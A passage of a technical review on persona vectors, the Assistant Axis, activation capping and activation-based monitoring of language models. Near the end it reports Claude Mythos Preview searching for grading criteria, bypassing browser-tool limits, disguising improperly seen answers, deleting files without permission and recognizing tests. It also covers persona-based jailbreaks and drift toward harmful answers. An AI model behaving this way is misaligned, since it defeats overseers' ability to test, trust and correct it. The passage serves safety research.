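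A judge that reads only text can also give a high trait score to a model that doesn't act on the trait. Sun and Zhang computed a vector for forgiveness and used it to steer Qwen in games where another player had betrayed the model. GPT-4.1-mini rated the steered answers as more forgiving, but in several games Qwen's choices became less forgiving. In one, Qwen wrote about carefully rebuilding confidence and then sent the other player less money. The same judge had also selected the answers used to compute the vector, so its bias toward forgiving language could have affected both the vector and the test, as Sun and Zhang acknowledge.

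Zeng and colleagues had gpt-oss-20b judge the answers, including its own. They compared its scores with GPT-4.1-mini's on a third model's answers and found similar trends, but this comparison can't rule out that gpt-oss-20b favours its own answers.

### When a model refuses to show the trait

The method needs answers that show the trait, and a model with strong safety training may not write any. When the instructions contained the word "evil", gpt-oss-20b refused, so Zeng and colleagues had no evil answers to use in the subtraction. They then computed a vector from a less restricted version of the same model and found that this vector also made the original more evil. The original evidently had a usable direction that the standard method couldn't extract.

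Steering may add little to a trait that a model already shows by default. Zeng and colleagues called a trait natural if it scored at least 70 without steering and the vector raised the score by no more than 10 points. By this definition, 24 of the 53 traits were natural in Qwen3-8B and 29 in gpt-oss-20b, including all nine traits concerned with carrying out tasks, such as resourcefulness. The small increases are partly a ceiling effect, because a score of 95 can't rise by more than 5 points.

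The discouraged answers also affect what the vector represents. Sun and Zhang found that Qwen's answers had similar projections on the altruism vector whether the instructions discouraged altruism or there were no instructions. The vector may therefore measure how much altruism is present, but not selfishness. The steering results are consistent with this. Adding the vector reliably made Qwen more generous, but subtracting it did not reliably make the model more selfish, and strong subtraction even raised some of its offers.

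### Breaking a persona vector into SAE features

An SAE trained on the same layer could show what a persona vector contains, but putting the vector through the SAE's encoder as if it were an activation gives misleading results. Mayne and colleagues showed why, using a vector for corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction, in Gemma 2 2B.

SAEs are trained on activations, but a persona vector is a difference between activations. The subtraction removes what the activations have in common and leaves a much shorter vector. The encoder's constants normally offset that common part, so without it they dominate the output. The corrigibility vector activated feature 4888 most strongly, at 95.0, but a vector of zeros activated the same feature at 89.1, and four of the top five features were the same for both. Lengthening the persona vector doesn't help, because the common part is still missing.

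The encoder also can't represent a feature being less active in the trait answers, because activation strengths are never negative. Of the features active on either set of prompts, 51% were more active on the prompts without corrigibility, and the encoder gives zero for these. Such a feature can also cause a false positive. Feature 14004 was active mainly on the prompts without corrigibility, and its direction is nearly opposite to that of feature 3517. Subtracting feature 14004 is therefore similar to adding feature 3517, so the encoder's output included feature 3517, even though that feature was rarely active on either set.

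Mayne and colleagues suggested encoding the activations on each side before subtracting. In the three-number example, suppose that each number is the average strength of one feature. The difference (1.5, 0, −0.5) then shows that the trait answers activate the first feature more, the second equally and the third less. The arithmetic also works for a full SAE. With the notation used earlier, each reconstruction is Df + c, so c cancels and the persona vector becomes

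v = D(f̄₊ − f̄₋) + (ē₊ − ē₋)

where f̄ is the average code and ē the average reconstruction error on each side. The last term is the part of the vector that the features can't explain. Mayne and colleagues had not yet tested this proposal. *Mechanistic Personality Analysis of LLMs* (2026) takes a related approach and ranks SAE features by how much they matter in texts that show a personality trait and texts that don't.

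Other researchers compare the persona vector with each feature's direction. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) did this with a crosscoder and found no close match. The highest cosine similarity was 0.38, between the sycophancy vector and one feature. The evil vector partly matched features for violence, manipulation and attempts to trick a model into misbehaving. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) reports lower similarities, about 0.17 for the best match, in a Qwen model fine-tuned on risky financial advice.

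Low similarities are expected if a trait combines many features. An equal sum of seven perpendicular directions has a cosine similarity of 0.38 with each of them, and a sum of 35 has a similarity of 0.17. But similarities would also be low if the dictionary had no features for the trait, so these comparisons alone can't tell the two cases apart.

The features that match a persona vector can still reveal an unwanted component in it. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, a feature for theatrical, philosophical prose was among the ten best matches for both the evil and hallucination vectors. This feature may represent role-play in general. A model told to be evil may write like a stage villain, and the evil vector would then include role-play as well as malice.

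### Persona vectors during pre-training

In a May 2026 study, Moskvoretskii and colleagues examined when these directions form. They computed vectors for evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humor from 17 snapshots of OLMo-3-7B, taken between 4 billion and 6.1 trillion tokens into its training.

A model in pre-training can't yet follow instructions the way a chatbot does, so the prompts were changed. They described a character called Alex, for example as someone who agrees with everybody, and the model continued a sentence about what Alex would do in some situation. The judge's filter was especially important here because early snapshots of the model often wrote nonsense.

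Usable vectors appeared after about 0.22% of training, or 13 billion tokens. They may form earlier, because the method can't work until the model writes coherent text. The evil vector had nearly its full effect almost as soon as it could be computed, while humor was only weakly steerable even at the end of training. Steering with the real vectors had 3 to 10 times the effect of steering with the controls, which were random directions and vectors computed after shuffling the labels of the answers.

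Vectors from early snapshots also steered the finished chat model, and those from later snapshots generally had a stronger effect. Post-training weakened the effect for evil and sycophancy, mainly at the stage that trains the model on preferences between answers. The results were similar for Apertus-8B, another open model, whose earliest available snapshot comes 1.4% of the way through training. But its evil vectors had almost no effect on the finished model if they came from before the model had trained on 13 trillion of its 15 trillion tokens.

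Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that pre-training creates these directions and that post-training only adjusts how strongly the model expresses them. Their evidence supports an early start, but the directions change considerably afterwards. The earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with those from the end of pre-training, so about 9% of an early vector's squared length lies along the later one. The steering was also strong enough that even a modest shared component could change the model's behavior. For evil in the finished OLMo model, they added a vector about half as long as a typical activation. A vector computed early in training can therefore show that a trait is already steerable, but researchers should compute a new one to monitor the finished model.

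## The Assistant Axis and drift between characters

A persona vector represents a single trait, but a language model can also play a whole character, such as a tutor, a pirate or an oracle. After post-training, its default character is a helpful AI assistant. In *The Assistant Axis* (January 2026), Christina Lu, Jack Gallagher and colleagues located this character among hundreds of others. They also measured how far models move away from it in conversation, which they call persona drift, and tested a way to limit it.

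*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) uses the term in a second sense, for a model that gradually loses a role someone has assigned to it, often by falling back into its default manner. For Lu and colleagues, the role that the model loses is the assistant.

### A map of 275 characters

The study used three open models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers used Claude Sonnet 4 to help list 275 roles, from gamer and consultant to ghost and hive, and wrote five instructions for each. Each model answered the same 240 questions after every instruction, which gave 1,200 answers per role. The researchers also collected 1,200 answers to these questions to capture the default assistant, using either no instruction or a neutral one such as "Respond as yourself".

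GPT-4.1-mini then judged whether the model had taken on the role fully, partly (it still called itself an AI) or not at all. Lu and colleagues averaged the middle-layer activations separately for answers that took on the role fully and those that did so partly, and kept each average based on at least ten answers. These averages are the role vectors, whereas a persona vector is the difference between the averages for two sets of answers.

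Each model had between 377 and 463 role vectors. To find the main ways they differ, the researchers used principal component analysis (PCA). PCA subtracts the average vector from each one, then finds the direction along which they vary most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variance, and so on. For example, if four characters lie at (3, 1), (3, −1), (−3, 1) and (−3, −1) after the subtraction, the variance is 9 along the first axis and 1 along the second, so the first component accounts for 90% of the total.

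Role vectors have thousands of dimensions, but 4 components accounted for 70% of the variance between roles in Gemma, 8 in Qwen and 19 in Llama. Lu and colleagues call the space spanned by these components "persona space". The components explained only 19–34% of the variance in activations on 18,777 ordinary chat answers, and the rest probably reflects the content and wording of the answers. The researchers acknowledge that their list of roles is incomplete, so other characters might add dimensions.

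The first component was very similar in all three models, with a correlation above 0.92 between the roles' positions in any two of them. Bards, ghosts and other fantastical figures were at one end, and evaluators, reviewers and consultants were at the other. Later components differed more. In Qwen and Llama, the second ran from collective beings such as swarms to individuals such as teenagers, while in Gemma it ran from informal to systematic characters.

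The default assistant lay almost at the professional end of the first component. With each component scaled so that its two most extreme roles are at 0 and 1, the assistant was 0.03 from that end. On the next nine components it was closer to the middle, at least 0.27 from either end.

### Why the axis is a contrast

The first component looks like a measure of similarity to the assistant, but Lu and colleagues defined the Assistant Axis separately, as a difference of means:

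axis = average default activation − average of the fully role-played role vectors

In the example with four characters, the second average is (0, 0). If the default assistant is at (4, 0), the axis is (4, 0), which is parallel to the first component. If the assistant is at (0, 2) instead, the first component stays the same, but the axis becomes (0, 2), which is perpendicular to it. PCA finds the direction along which the characters differ most, which may have nothing to do with the assistant.

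In Llama 3.1 70B, an earlier model than the Llama in the main experiments, the default assistant did not lie at either end of the first component. In the three main models, the cosine similarity between the axis and the first component was above 0.71 at the middle layer, so the two directions were at most about 45 degrees apart. The January abstract of *The Assistant Axis* calls the axis the leading component of persona space, but the abstract for the ICML 2026 conference omits this.

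Steering gave some evidence that the axis tracks how closely the model keeps to its assistant character. When Qwen was told to be a debugger and asked its name, it normally answered that it was Qwen. When the researchers pushed its activations along the axis, away from the assistant, it claimed to be a software developer called Alex Carter. A stronger push made Llama and Gemma write in a mystical, theatrical style. The axis may therefore reflect style as well as character, since role-played answers are probably more colorful than the assistant's.

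### The axis in base models

To see whether post-training creates these directions, Lu and colleagues had the base version of Gemma 2 27B read the answers that the chat version had written in each role, then repeated the PCA. The first three components had cosine similarities of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83 with those of the chat model. The base model evidently distinguishes the characters in much the same way when it reads their answers. It did not write the answers, so we can't infer that it would also play the characters similarly.

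Lu and colleagues also took the axes from the chat versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and used them to steer the base versions. The base models completed openings such as "My job is to" 400 times at each steering strength. When steered toward the assistant, they wrote more often as helpful professionals, such as therapists and consultants, and less often as speakers with a religious purpose. Lu and colleagues conclude that the axis comes mainly from helpful human characters in the pre-training text, and that post-training adds further associations such as being an AI. This agrees with Moskvoretskii and colleagues' finding that vectors for single traits appear early in pre-training.

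A mixed origin could help explain why the character is unstable. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) summarizes an argument by the blogger nostalgebraist that the assistant is a fictional character that post-training never fully defines, and that patterns from the training data fill in the rest.

### Which conversations cause drift

For longer conversations, the researchers had Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 play the user. The four kinds of conversation were coding help, writing help, therapy-like talks and philosophical discussions about AI. Each kind had five user profiles with 20 topics, which gave 100 conversations of up to 15 turns.

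The models mostly stayed near the assistant persona in coding and writing conversations but drifted away from it in therapy-like and philosophical ones. This held for all three models and all three simulated users, with some variation. Gemma also drifted in some writing conversations, probably because users asked for particular creative voices, and Llama drifted more in philosophical conversations than in therapy-like ones.

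Lu and colleagues then used a regression on whole-text embeddings of 15,000 user messages to predict where the model's next answer would lie on the axis. The regression explained 53% to 77% of the variance in that position (R² of 0.53 to 0.77), but only 10% of the variance in the change since the previous answer. Requests for checklists, technical explanations and edits kept the model near the assistant end of the axis. Pressure on the model to reflect on its own nature, emotional disclosures and requests for a distinctive literary voice moved it away.

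"Drift" may therefore be a misleading word, because the model seems to respond mostly to the latest message and does not just move further from the assistant with each turn. It can also move back toward the assistant. In one conversation, the first message told Qwen to play a broker of insider information, and its projection started far from the assistant. After several practical questions, the projection had returned to the normal range, and Qwen refused the next harmful request in half of the repeated attempts.

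However, the high R² may partly reflect the topic of conversation. An embedding easily separates a question about code from one about consciousness, and conversations on these two topics have different average positions on the axis. Running a separate regression within each topic would show how much the individual message matters.

The simulated users are a more serious weakness. They were told that the purpose of the role-play was "evoking interesting persona behavior", so the conversations may be more provocative than real ones. People read all the transcripts to check that they sounded natural, but models are imperfect stand-ins for users. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) describes a direction for the user's role that points modestly away from most assistant traits, such as being accommodating, rational and cooperative. This suggests that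 a model has to suppress some of its assistant habits to play a convincing user.

Models may also drift more during coding than *The Assistant Axis* suggested. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 models from 10 organizations in long sessions as coding agents, measuring their behavior rather than their activations. Some drifted a lot and others little, mainly in tone and in how they presented themselves. Compacting the earlier conversation to save space did not reliably reset the drift, but a single anchoring prompt largely restored the assistant's manner. The coding conversations in *The Assistant Axis* may have been too short to reveal this drift.

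### Distance from the assistant and harmful answers

Leaving the assistant character isn't harmful in itself, since a user may want a pirate story. To test whether it makes harm more likely, Lu and colleagues combined the 275 roles with 10 unrelated questions and recorded where each first answer fell on the axis. They then continued each of these 2,750 conversations with 440 harmful questions, such as how to carry out a ransomware attack.

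The second answer was harmful more often when the first was further from the assistant end of the axis. The correlation was between 0.39 and 0.52, so distance accounted for 15–27% of the variance in the rate of harmful answers. First answers near the assistant end very rarely led to harmful ones. Further out, the rate also depended on the character. The angel and the demon were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

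A high projection is therefore a better sign of safety than a low one is of danger. The experiment also gives only indirect evidence about drift, because the researchers assigned the characters. The role instruction was still in the conversation when the harmful question came, so it could have caused both the low projection and the harmful answer.

The case studies are closer to unprompted drift. In one, a user became convinced that Qwen was conscious and mentioned that relatives were worried. As its projection onto the Assistant Axis fell, Qwen went from hedging to telling the user, "You're touching the edges of something real". In another, Llama drifted while talking with a simulated user in distress and eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts. Because the researchers selected these conversations, the examples show that such failures can happen without an explicit attack, but not how often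 they happen.

### Activation capping

Ordinary steering adds the same amount to every activation, even when the model is behaving normally. Activation capping, which Lu and colleagues propose instead, acts only when the projection on the axis falls below a floor:

h ← h − v · min(h·v − τ, 0)

Here h is the activation, v is the unit vector along the axis and τ is the floor. If the floor is 5 and the projection is 2, the minimum is 2 − 5 = −3, and subtracting −3 times v adds 3 units along the axis. If the projection is 7, the minimum is 0, so the activation stays the same.

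To choose the floor, the researchers collected the projections of 912,000 answers from the earlier experiments and tried the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. The 25th percentile gave the best balance between safety and capability, and it was close to the default assistant's average projection. This is puzzling because the assistant should lie near the top of a range made up largely of other characters.

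The percentiles are probably counted from the assistant's end of the axis, because *Social Priors* (2026), which reused the released settings, describes the capping vector as pointing away from the assistant. If so, about three quarters of the 912,000 answers lie below the floor, and capping affects the characters the model plays much more often than "25th percentile" suggests.

Capping a single layer had too little effect. The best settings covered layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen and layers 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama. Lu and colleagues report no capping results for Gemma.

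They tested the method on 1,100 persona-based attacks, which tell the model to play someone likely to comply with a harmful request, such as a violent extremist. Without capping, such attacks succeeded 65–89% of the time across the three models. Capping reduced the rate of harmful answers by nearly 60%, which would still leave roughly 26–35% of attacks successful.

Capping had little effect on scores in tests of instruction following (541 problems), general knowledge (1,400), math (1,000) and emotional intelligence (171), and some settings raised the scores slightly. But the researchers chose the settings using the same attacks and tests, so capping could do worse on new ones. None of the four tests measures fiction writing or role-play that a user wants, where capping seems most likely to do damage because it stops the model from moving far from the assistant character.

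The researchers also replayed the case studies' user messages with capping. Qwen discussed its possible consciousness more cautiously, and Llama recognized the signs of distress and suggested contact with other people. Capping along the first principal component reduced harmful answers less than capping along the contrast did.

All three models are very different from the systems that most people now use. None is a mixture-of-experts model, and none reasoned step by step before answering, because the researchers turned off Qwen's reasoning mode. Lu and colleagues say the experiments need to be repeated on frontier and reasoning models.

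### Other languages and other measures

*The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (Yoo, Rozen and Harris, 2026) is a replication that supports the direction but not the floor. It extracted the axis again from Qwen3 32B with only 30 roles and 50 questions. The new axis had a cosine similarity of 0.964 with the published one, so the result doesn't depend on the full list of roles. Yoo, Rozen and Harris then had GPT-5.6 Sol translate the material into 30 other languages, though no person checked the translations. Similarity to the English axis ranged from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish. Two separate runs in Swahili had a similarity of 0.886 to each other, so random variation explains little of that gap.

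In all 30 languages, the model's average default activation was below the floor calibrated on English. Capping would therefore change ordinary answers, most of all in languages with little text on the web. Yoo and colleagues did not test capping in these languages, so its effect on the answers is unknown.

The English direction transferred better than its cosine similarities suggest. The researchers steered Qwen away from the assistant in nine languages during a persona-based attack. Each language's own axis raised the rate of harmful answers by only 2.1 percentage points more than the English axis did. A monitor could perhaps use the English direction with a separate threshold for each language.

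*Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) found that the assistant shares some SAE features with the characters it plays. Gemma 3 4B answered as the assistant, played one of four characters (a janitor, a teacher, a factory robot and a dog) or wrote a story. At the middle of the three layers studied, 225 features passed the paper's filters. The assistant and the played characters had 44 of these in common, while the assistant and the stories had seven. A single axis can also hide this overlap, because it gives the impression that a model becomes less of an assistant as it becomes more of something else.

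Strengthening certain features during a conversation made the model stop playing its character and begin to comment, as the assistant, on how to play the part. Danilov and colleagues conclude that when a model plays a character, it keeps a core of assistant features and adds others. But the core is small, since only 15 features across the three layers clearly induced assistant behavior.

Danilov and colleagues also found features that separate the detached assistant from immersed role-play and storytelling. These features sometimes became active in ordinary conversations when the user expressed strong emotions, and the assistant's answers turned theatrical. They regard this as the counterpart of drift along the Assistant Axis. Gemma entered the immersed state at once, whereas Llama 3.1 8B moved into it over several turns, so gradual drift may not be a general pattern.

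*The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) provides separate evidence that the assistant has a special position. It compares 23 personas as possible reference points for how a model in one character evaluates text written in another. The assistant ranked among the top three in seven of the eight cases where the evaluating character was distinctive, but 15th or lower when that character resembled the assistant.

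The fine-tuning experiments in *Social Priors* suggest a limit to what capping can correct. Researchers trained four versions of a model on different descriptions of AI users. All four moved away from the original along the Assistant Axis, the antisocial version furthest. Capping this movement did not change how strongly the models endorsed the social world they were trained on. In these models, the shift along the axis was probably a side effect of the new attitudes rather than their cause.

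## Monitoring behaviour by reading directions

The simplest way to use a direction is to read it without changing the model's activations. The model computes the activations anyway, so a monitor adds only one dot product per token, which takes a few thousand multiplications compared with the billions the model performs. This is so little extra computation that a company can check every conversation. Whether the alarms are useful depends on how rare the behaviour is and on whether the direction still works on text unlike the examples used to find it.

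### From a projection to an alarm

A sycophancy monitor projects the activation at each token onto a sycophancy direction, pools the projections into one score for the answer, and raises an alarm if the score is above a threshold. The alarm might lead to a log entry, a check by a second model, a human review or a blocked answer.

The pooling method affects which answers score highest. Suppose one six-token answer has projections of 0.2, 0.1, 4.8, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.5, and another has a projection of 1.5 on every token. The second has the higher average (1.5 against 1.0), but the first has the higher maximum. The maximum suits brief events, such as one dangerous line in a long program, and the average suits a tone that runs through the whole answer. However, the maximum gives long answers more chances to trigger a false alarm. If each token has a 1 in 10,000 chance of exceeding the threshold by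 accident, false alarms will occur in 1% of 100-token answers but 18% of 2,000-token answers. A third option is to read a single token where the model tends to gather information about the whole prompt, such as the marker that ends the user's turn.

Researchers set the threshold with labelled examples. To limit false alarms to 1% of harmless conversations, they place it at the 99th percentile of the harmless scores, then count how many harmful conversations score above it. To compare monitors without choosing a threshold, they often use the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful example scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect monitor scores 1.

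### Rare behavior and false alarms

Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is bad, and a monitor catches 90% of the bad ones but also flags 1% of the rest. Out of a million conversations, 100 are bad and the monitor catches 90 of them. It also flags 9,999 harmless ones, so only about 0.9% of its alarms are right. The table shows how much this improves with fewer false alarms:

| Monitor | Bad conversations caught | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
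|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90%, flags 1% of harmless | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Catches 90%, flags 0.1% of harmless | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |
| Catches 90%, flags 0.01% of harmless | 90 | 100 | 47% |
| First monitor, then an equally good second check | 81 | 100 | 45% |

The last row assumes that the two checks make errors independently. This is optimistic, because both might misclassify a crime novel about poisoning.

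A monitor with a high AUC can still flag more harmless conversations than bad ones when bad ones are rare. A monitor that ranks every bad conversation above 99.9% of the harmless ones has an AUC of 0.999. In about a million conversations, 100 of them bad, it would have to flag about 1,000 harmless ones to catch all the bad ones.

Some of the behaviors that worry developers most are even rarer. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Mythos Preview, automated monitoring found clear cases of covering up wrongdoing in fewer than one in a million coding transcripts. At a rate of one in a million, only about one in 11,000 alarms from the first monitor in the table would be correct.

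### SAE features against probes

An SAE feature, a probe and a persona vector can each serve as the detector, but they have different requirements:

| Detector | How researchers get it | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| SAE feature | Choose a feature that matches the concept | A trained SAE that has such a feature |
| Probe | Train a classifier on labelled activations | Examples with and without the behavior |
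| Persona vector | Subtract one average activation from another | A description of the trait, a judge model, and answers that show the trait |

All three also need labelled examples for setting the threshold.

A probe and a persona vector can point in different directions even when they come from the same examples, because the persona vector is a difference between average activations and ignores how much each activation varies. Suppose two activations average (1, 2) for bad answers and (0, 0) for harmless ones, and vary independently with standard deviations of 0.25 and 4. The persona vector points mostly along the second activation, and the two groups' averages are only 0.6 standard deviations apart in the vector's direction. They are 4 standard deviations apart along the first activation, which a trained probe can learn to rely on.

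In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared SAE features with probes for detecting harmful intent in prompts to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. For training, they used harmful requests from the safety benchmark HarmBench and ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset. They added jailbreaks, texts meant to trick a model into complying, to some of the harmful requests. They also placed harmful text inside harmless requests, such as a request to count the words in that text. The 3,850 test prompts came from other collections and used new jailbreaks and new harmless requests, such as repeating the text in capitals.

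An ordinary linear probe had an AUC of 1.0 on familiar kinds of prompts and 0.999 on new ones. The best single SAE feature couldn't separate the training examples. A probe that used about 20 features could, but it did clearly worse than the ordinary probe on the new prompts. Fine-tuning the SAEs on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

Some of the loss came from the SAE's reconstruction error. Smith and colleagues trained a linear probe on the reconstructions from the original SAEs and compared it with a probe trained on the activations themselves. The reconstruction probe scored only 0.002 lower on familiar prompts, but 0.048 lower on new ones. They had expected SAE features to do better on changed data, because a few clean concepts should carry over more reliably than a direction fitted to thousands of numbers. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, or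 these SAEs may not have learned the right ones, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

The probe's score was near-perfect, but the test was too small to show how it would perform when the behaviour is rare. Even if all 3,850 test prompts had been harmless and the probe had flagged none, its true false alarm rate could still be about 0.08%. At that rate, if one conversation in 10,000 were bad, most alarms would be false.

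Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, made a broader comparison with 113 classification tasks, from recognizing front-page headlines to judging whether one sentence implies another. For each task, they tried five standard kinds of classifier, chose the one that did best on validation data, and tested it on new examples. They then repeated the process with probes on SAE features added to the options. They chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average test performance fell slightly.

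Kantamneni and colleagues then made the tasks harder in ways that might favor SAEs. They cut the training data to as few as two examples, made one class as rare as 5%, and gave up to half of the examples the wrong label. SAE probes brought no meaningful average improvement in any of these conditions. They also ran eight tasks in which the test data differed from the training data. For example, they trained probes to find the phrase "living room" in English sentences and tested them in another language. SAE probes often did worse than ordinary ones on these tasks.

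An advantage of SAE probes is that people can use the feature labels to prune them. In the living room task, the probe used eight features, including one labelled as about living rooms and another as about materials for scientific experiments. Keeping only the most relevant feature raised the AUC on the changed data by 0.024. Nobody could prune an ordinary probe this way, because its thousands of weights have no labels.

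Other results are mixed. Smith and colleagues cite an Anthropic study of biology-related misuse, which found a slight advantage for SAE features when it used each feature's maximum activation over the prompt. They report that Kantamneni and colleagues found this pooling can beat an ordinary probe that reads one token, but doesn't consistently beat a probe that learns which tokens to attend to. They also cite work by the evaluation group Apollo Research in which ordinary probes detected deception better than SAE probes did. Both main comparisons used models with at most 9 billion parameters. Still, a probe is the better default for a concept that researchers can name and illustrate with examples.

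### Concepts nobody thought to label

These comparisons leave out the main argument for SAEs, which is that they can reveal a concept before anyone thinks to look for it. When Smith and colleagues examined the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts in their data, they found one that responded to question marks. All the questions were in Alpaca, so a probe could have done well on this data by treating questions as harmless. The researchers removed this and other accidental differences before training the final probes, so the SAEs probably improved the probes that outperformed them.

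Ordinary probes can also find such flaws. Kantamneni and colleagues got similar results by running one over pre-training text and reading the highest-scoring passages. Smith and colleagues suspect that this would have worked for them too, although they might never have thought to look. Kantamneni and colleagues write in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about their study, that future SAEs might still prove more useful for monitoring than those available in 2025.

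The question mark feature also revealed something about the data rather than the model. The stronger claim is that SAEs can reveal unexpected behavior in the model itself, and the best evidence for this comes from their use on a frontier model.

### Screening a frontier model's training

While training Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic used SAE features to search for worrying behavior. It trained an SAE on activations from about two thirds of the way through the model, then selected features for a list of concepts that included deception, distress and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored), along with other features that had stood out in earlier investigations. Anthropic regularly sampled transcripts from post-training and flagged those in which a feature's maximum activation was in the 99th percentile of a calibration set.

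This rule flags about 1% of ordinary transcripts for each feature. With 50 independent features, 39% of ordinary transcripts would get at least one flag, so the later steps had to do most of the filtering. A Claude-based pipeline grouped the flagged transcripts into clusters and removed those in which the model was only reading about the concept or writing fiction about it. People then read the most worrying clusters.

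In one transcript, a "strategic manipulation" feature was active while the model searched the file system for its task's grading criteria and eventually found them. In another, features for stealthy investigation and bypassing security were active while the model got around the limits of its browser tools to run shell commands. In a third, a bug had left the model without a tool for deleting files, so it emptied them instead, and a guilt feature became active. Anthropic feared that rewarding this last workaround could teach the model to ignore restrictions more generally.

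These examples show that SAE features can lead researchers to transcripts worth reading. But without knowing how many flags were useful or how many problems the features missed, we can't tell whether a text-only monitor would have done as well.

A case from an earlier version of the model is more informative because it shows when the features became active. The model ran too broad a search and accidentally saw an answer it had been instructed not to look up. No worrying features were active during the search. Once the answer appeared, features for cheating and for possessing privileged information became strongly active, followed by features for avoiding suspicion as the model disguised what it knew. In this case, though, the text was also revealing, since the model wrote that its confidence interval should look "tight but not implausibly tight".

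Anthropic also used persona vectors, along with emotion vectors computed from stories about characters with particular emotions. It compared moments before a destructive action, such as deleting files without permission, with moments in similar transcripts before the model stopped to think. On average, projections onto vectors for positive emotions were higher before destructive actions, and projections onto vectors for negative emotions and for careful personas such as "cautious" and "perfectionist" were lower. A difference in averages doesn't guarantee that an alarm could tell individual cases apart.

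### Following several personas through an answer

Most monitors reduce an answer to one score, but projections can also show how the answer develops. In May 2026, Herrmann and colleagues tracked the directions for their eight reasoning roles token by token while four open models answered 2,660 multiple-choice questions. On average, the direction for the interpreter, which restates the problem, was strongest at the start, and the direction for the arbiter, which commits to an answer, was strongest at the end.

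To check whether the directions matched the text, they had Llama 3.3 70B assign one role to every paragraph, then ranked the eight roles by their average projection over that paragraph. A paragraph scores 1 if the assigned role ranks first, ½ if it ranks second, and so on. A random ranking would average 0.34. The table compares the vectors' average score with that of a fixed ranking from the most to the least common role:

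| Model | Persona vectors | Most common roles first |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen 14B | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3.1 Nemotron Nano 8B | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B Instruct | 0.35 | 0.59 |

The vectors did better than the fixed ranking in only two models, and only slightly better in one of them. Qwen's score is close to chance, possibly because of the choice of layer. Herrmann and colleagues reused layers they had selected for a different set of personas, and for Qwen that was layer 0, where an activation holds little information beyond the token itself. Assigning only one role per paragraph may also understate the agreement, since a paragraph can both explore an idea and check it.

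In the DeepSeek model, the best predictor of a wrong answer was a high last-token projection for the monitor role, which tracks progress and confusion. Herrmann and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the model had not settled on an answer. But they limited sequences to 3,072 tokens, so some of these answers may have been cut off mid-reasoning, which a token count would detect just as well.

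### Measuring whether a model recognizes a test

Safety tests are less informative if a model recognizes them and behaves better as a result. In 2025, Apollo Research introduced the term evaluation awareness for a model's ability and tendency to notice that it is being tested. When Apollo showed Claude Sonnet 3.7 a transcript from a test, the model almost always identified it as a test of alignment. Fortune (2025) later reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 also often recognized tests. A model can write that it may be in a test, but it could also represent the situation as a test without mentioning it.

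For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic looked for this unstated awareness in the activations. Its main tool was an activation verbalizer, a version of the model that it had trained to describe a single activation in words. Anthropic applied it to the colon that opens each of the model's turns, where the model often stores information about its coming answer. It then graded the descriptions for signs that the model represented the conversation as a test. The conversations came from automated audits, in which another model plays the user in risky scenarios. Anthropic excluded scenarios that mentioned testing or monitoring.

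| Material | Unit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Audits | Turns | 83.0% no awareness, 9.4% ambiguous, 7.6% aware |
| Audits | Separate conversations | 71.3% no unstated awareness |
| Internal coding sessions | About 2,700 turns | 7 turns aware (0.3%) |

In most of that 7.6% of turns, the model's text did not mention a test. The rate was particularly high in scenarios about shutdown, high-stakes work with a lot of autonomy, and discovering unethical or dangerous information. For instance, when the model declined to buy weapons-grade uranium on a fictional darknet market, its reasoning discussed nuclear proliferation, but the verbalizer described the exchange as a safety evaluation.

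Anthropic reports awareness in about 29% of transcripts, apparently counting whole conversations, since 71.3% of those had no unstated awareness. This is consistent with the much lower rate per turn, because one turn showing awareness is enough to count the whole conversation. If each turn had an independent 7.6% chance of showing awareness, 27% of four-turn conversations would contain at least one such turn. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* cites the 29% figure to argue that control of such models can't rest mainly on pre-release tests and needs staged deployment and live monitoring.

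The rates are uncertain because they depend on the verbalizer, which can invent details. The low rate in coding sessions suggests that it doesn't flag evaluation awareness indiscriminately, but ordinary coding differs from the audits in subject as well as in being real. Anthropic acknowledges that false signs could be more common in real conversations with higher stakes. Anthropic also computed a direction for evaluation awareness, using the same difference-of-means method as for a persona vector, from prompts that described a situation as a test and prompts that didn't. This probe was noisy and correlated only weakly with the verbalizer's results. The uranium case was one of four examples that both methods flagged.

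To see whether the awareness affected behavior, Anthropic suppressed it in an early version of the model. It computed three directions by contrasting pairs of prompts:

- An agent recognizes that it is being tested, or does not.
- Someone is monitoring the outputs, or nobody is.
- An agent behaves differently when observed, or does not.

It subtracted each direction in turn from the activations at every layer, scaled to a tenth of the typical activation length in the middle layer. Larger amounts began to produce unusual output. As controls, it used directions from unrelated pairs, such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving one.

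Suppressing these directions reduced how often the model mentioned being tested and moderately increased misaligned behavior. The increase was largest for cooperation with human misuse. It was smaller for cooperation with harmful instructions from the operator and for deception, where no transcript scored above 4 out of 10. Even with suppression, the model misbehaved less than Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did without it.

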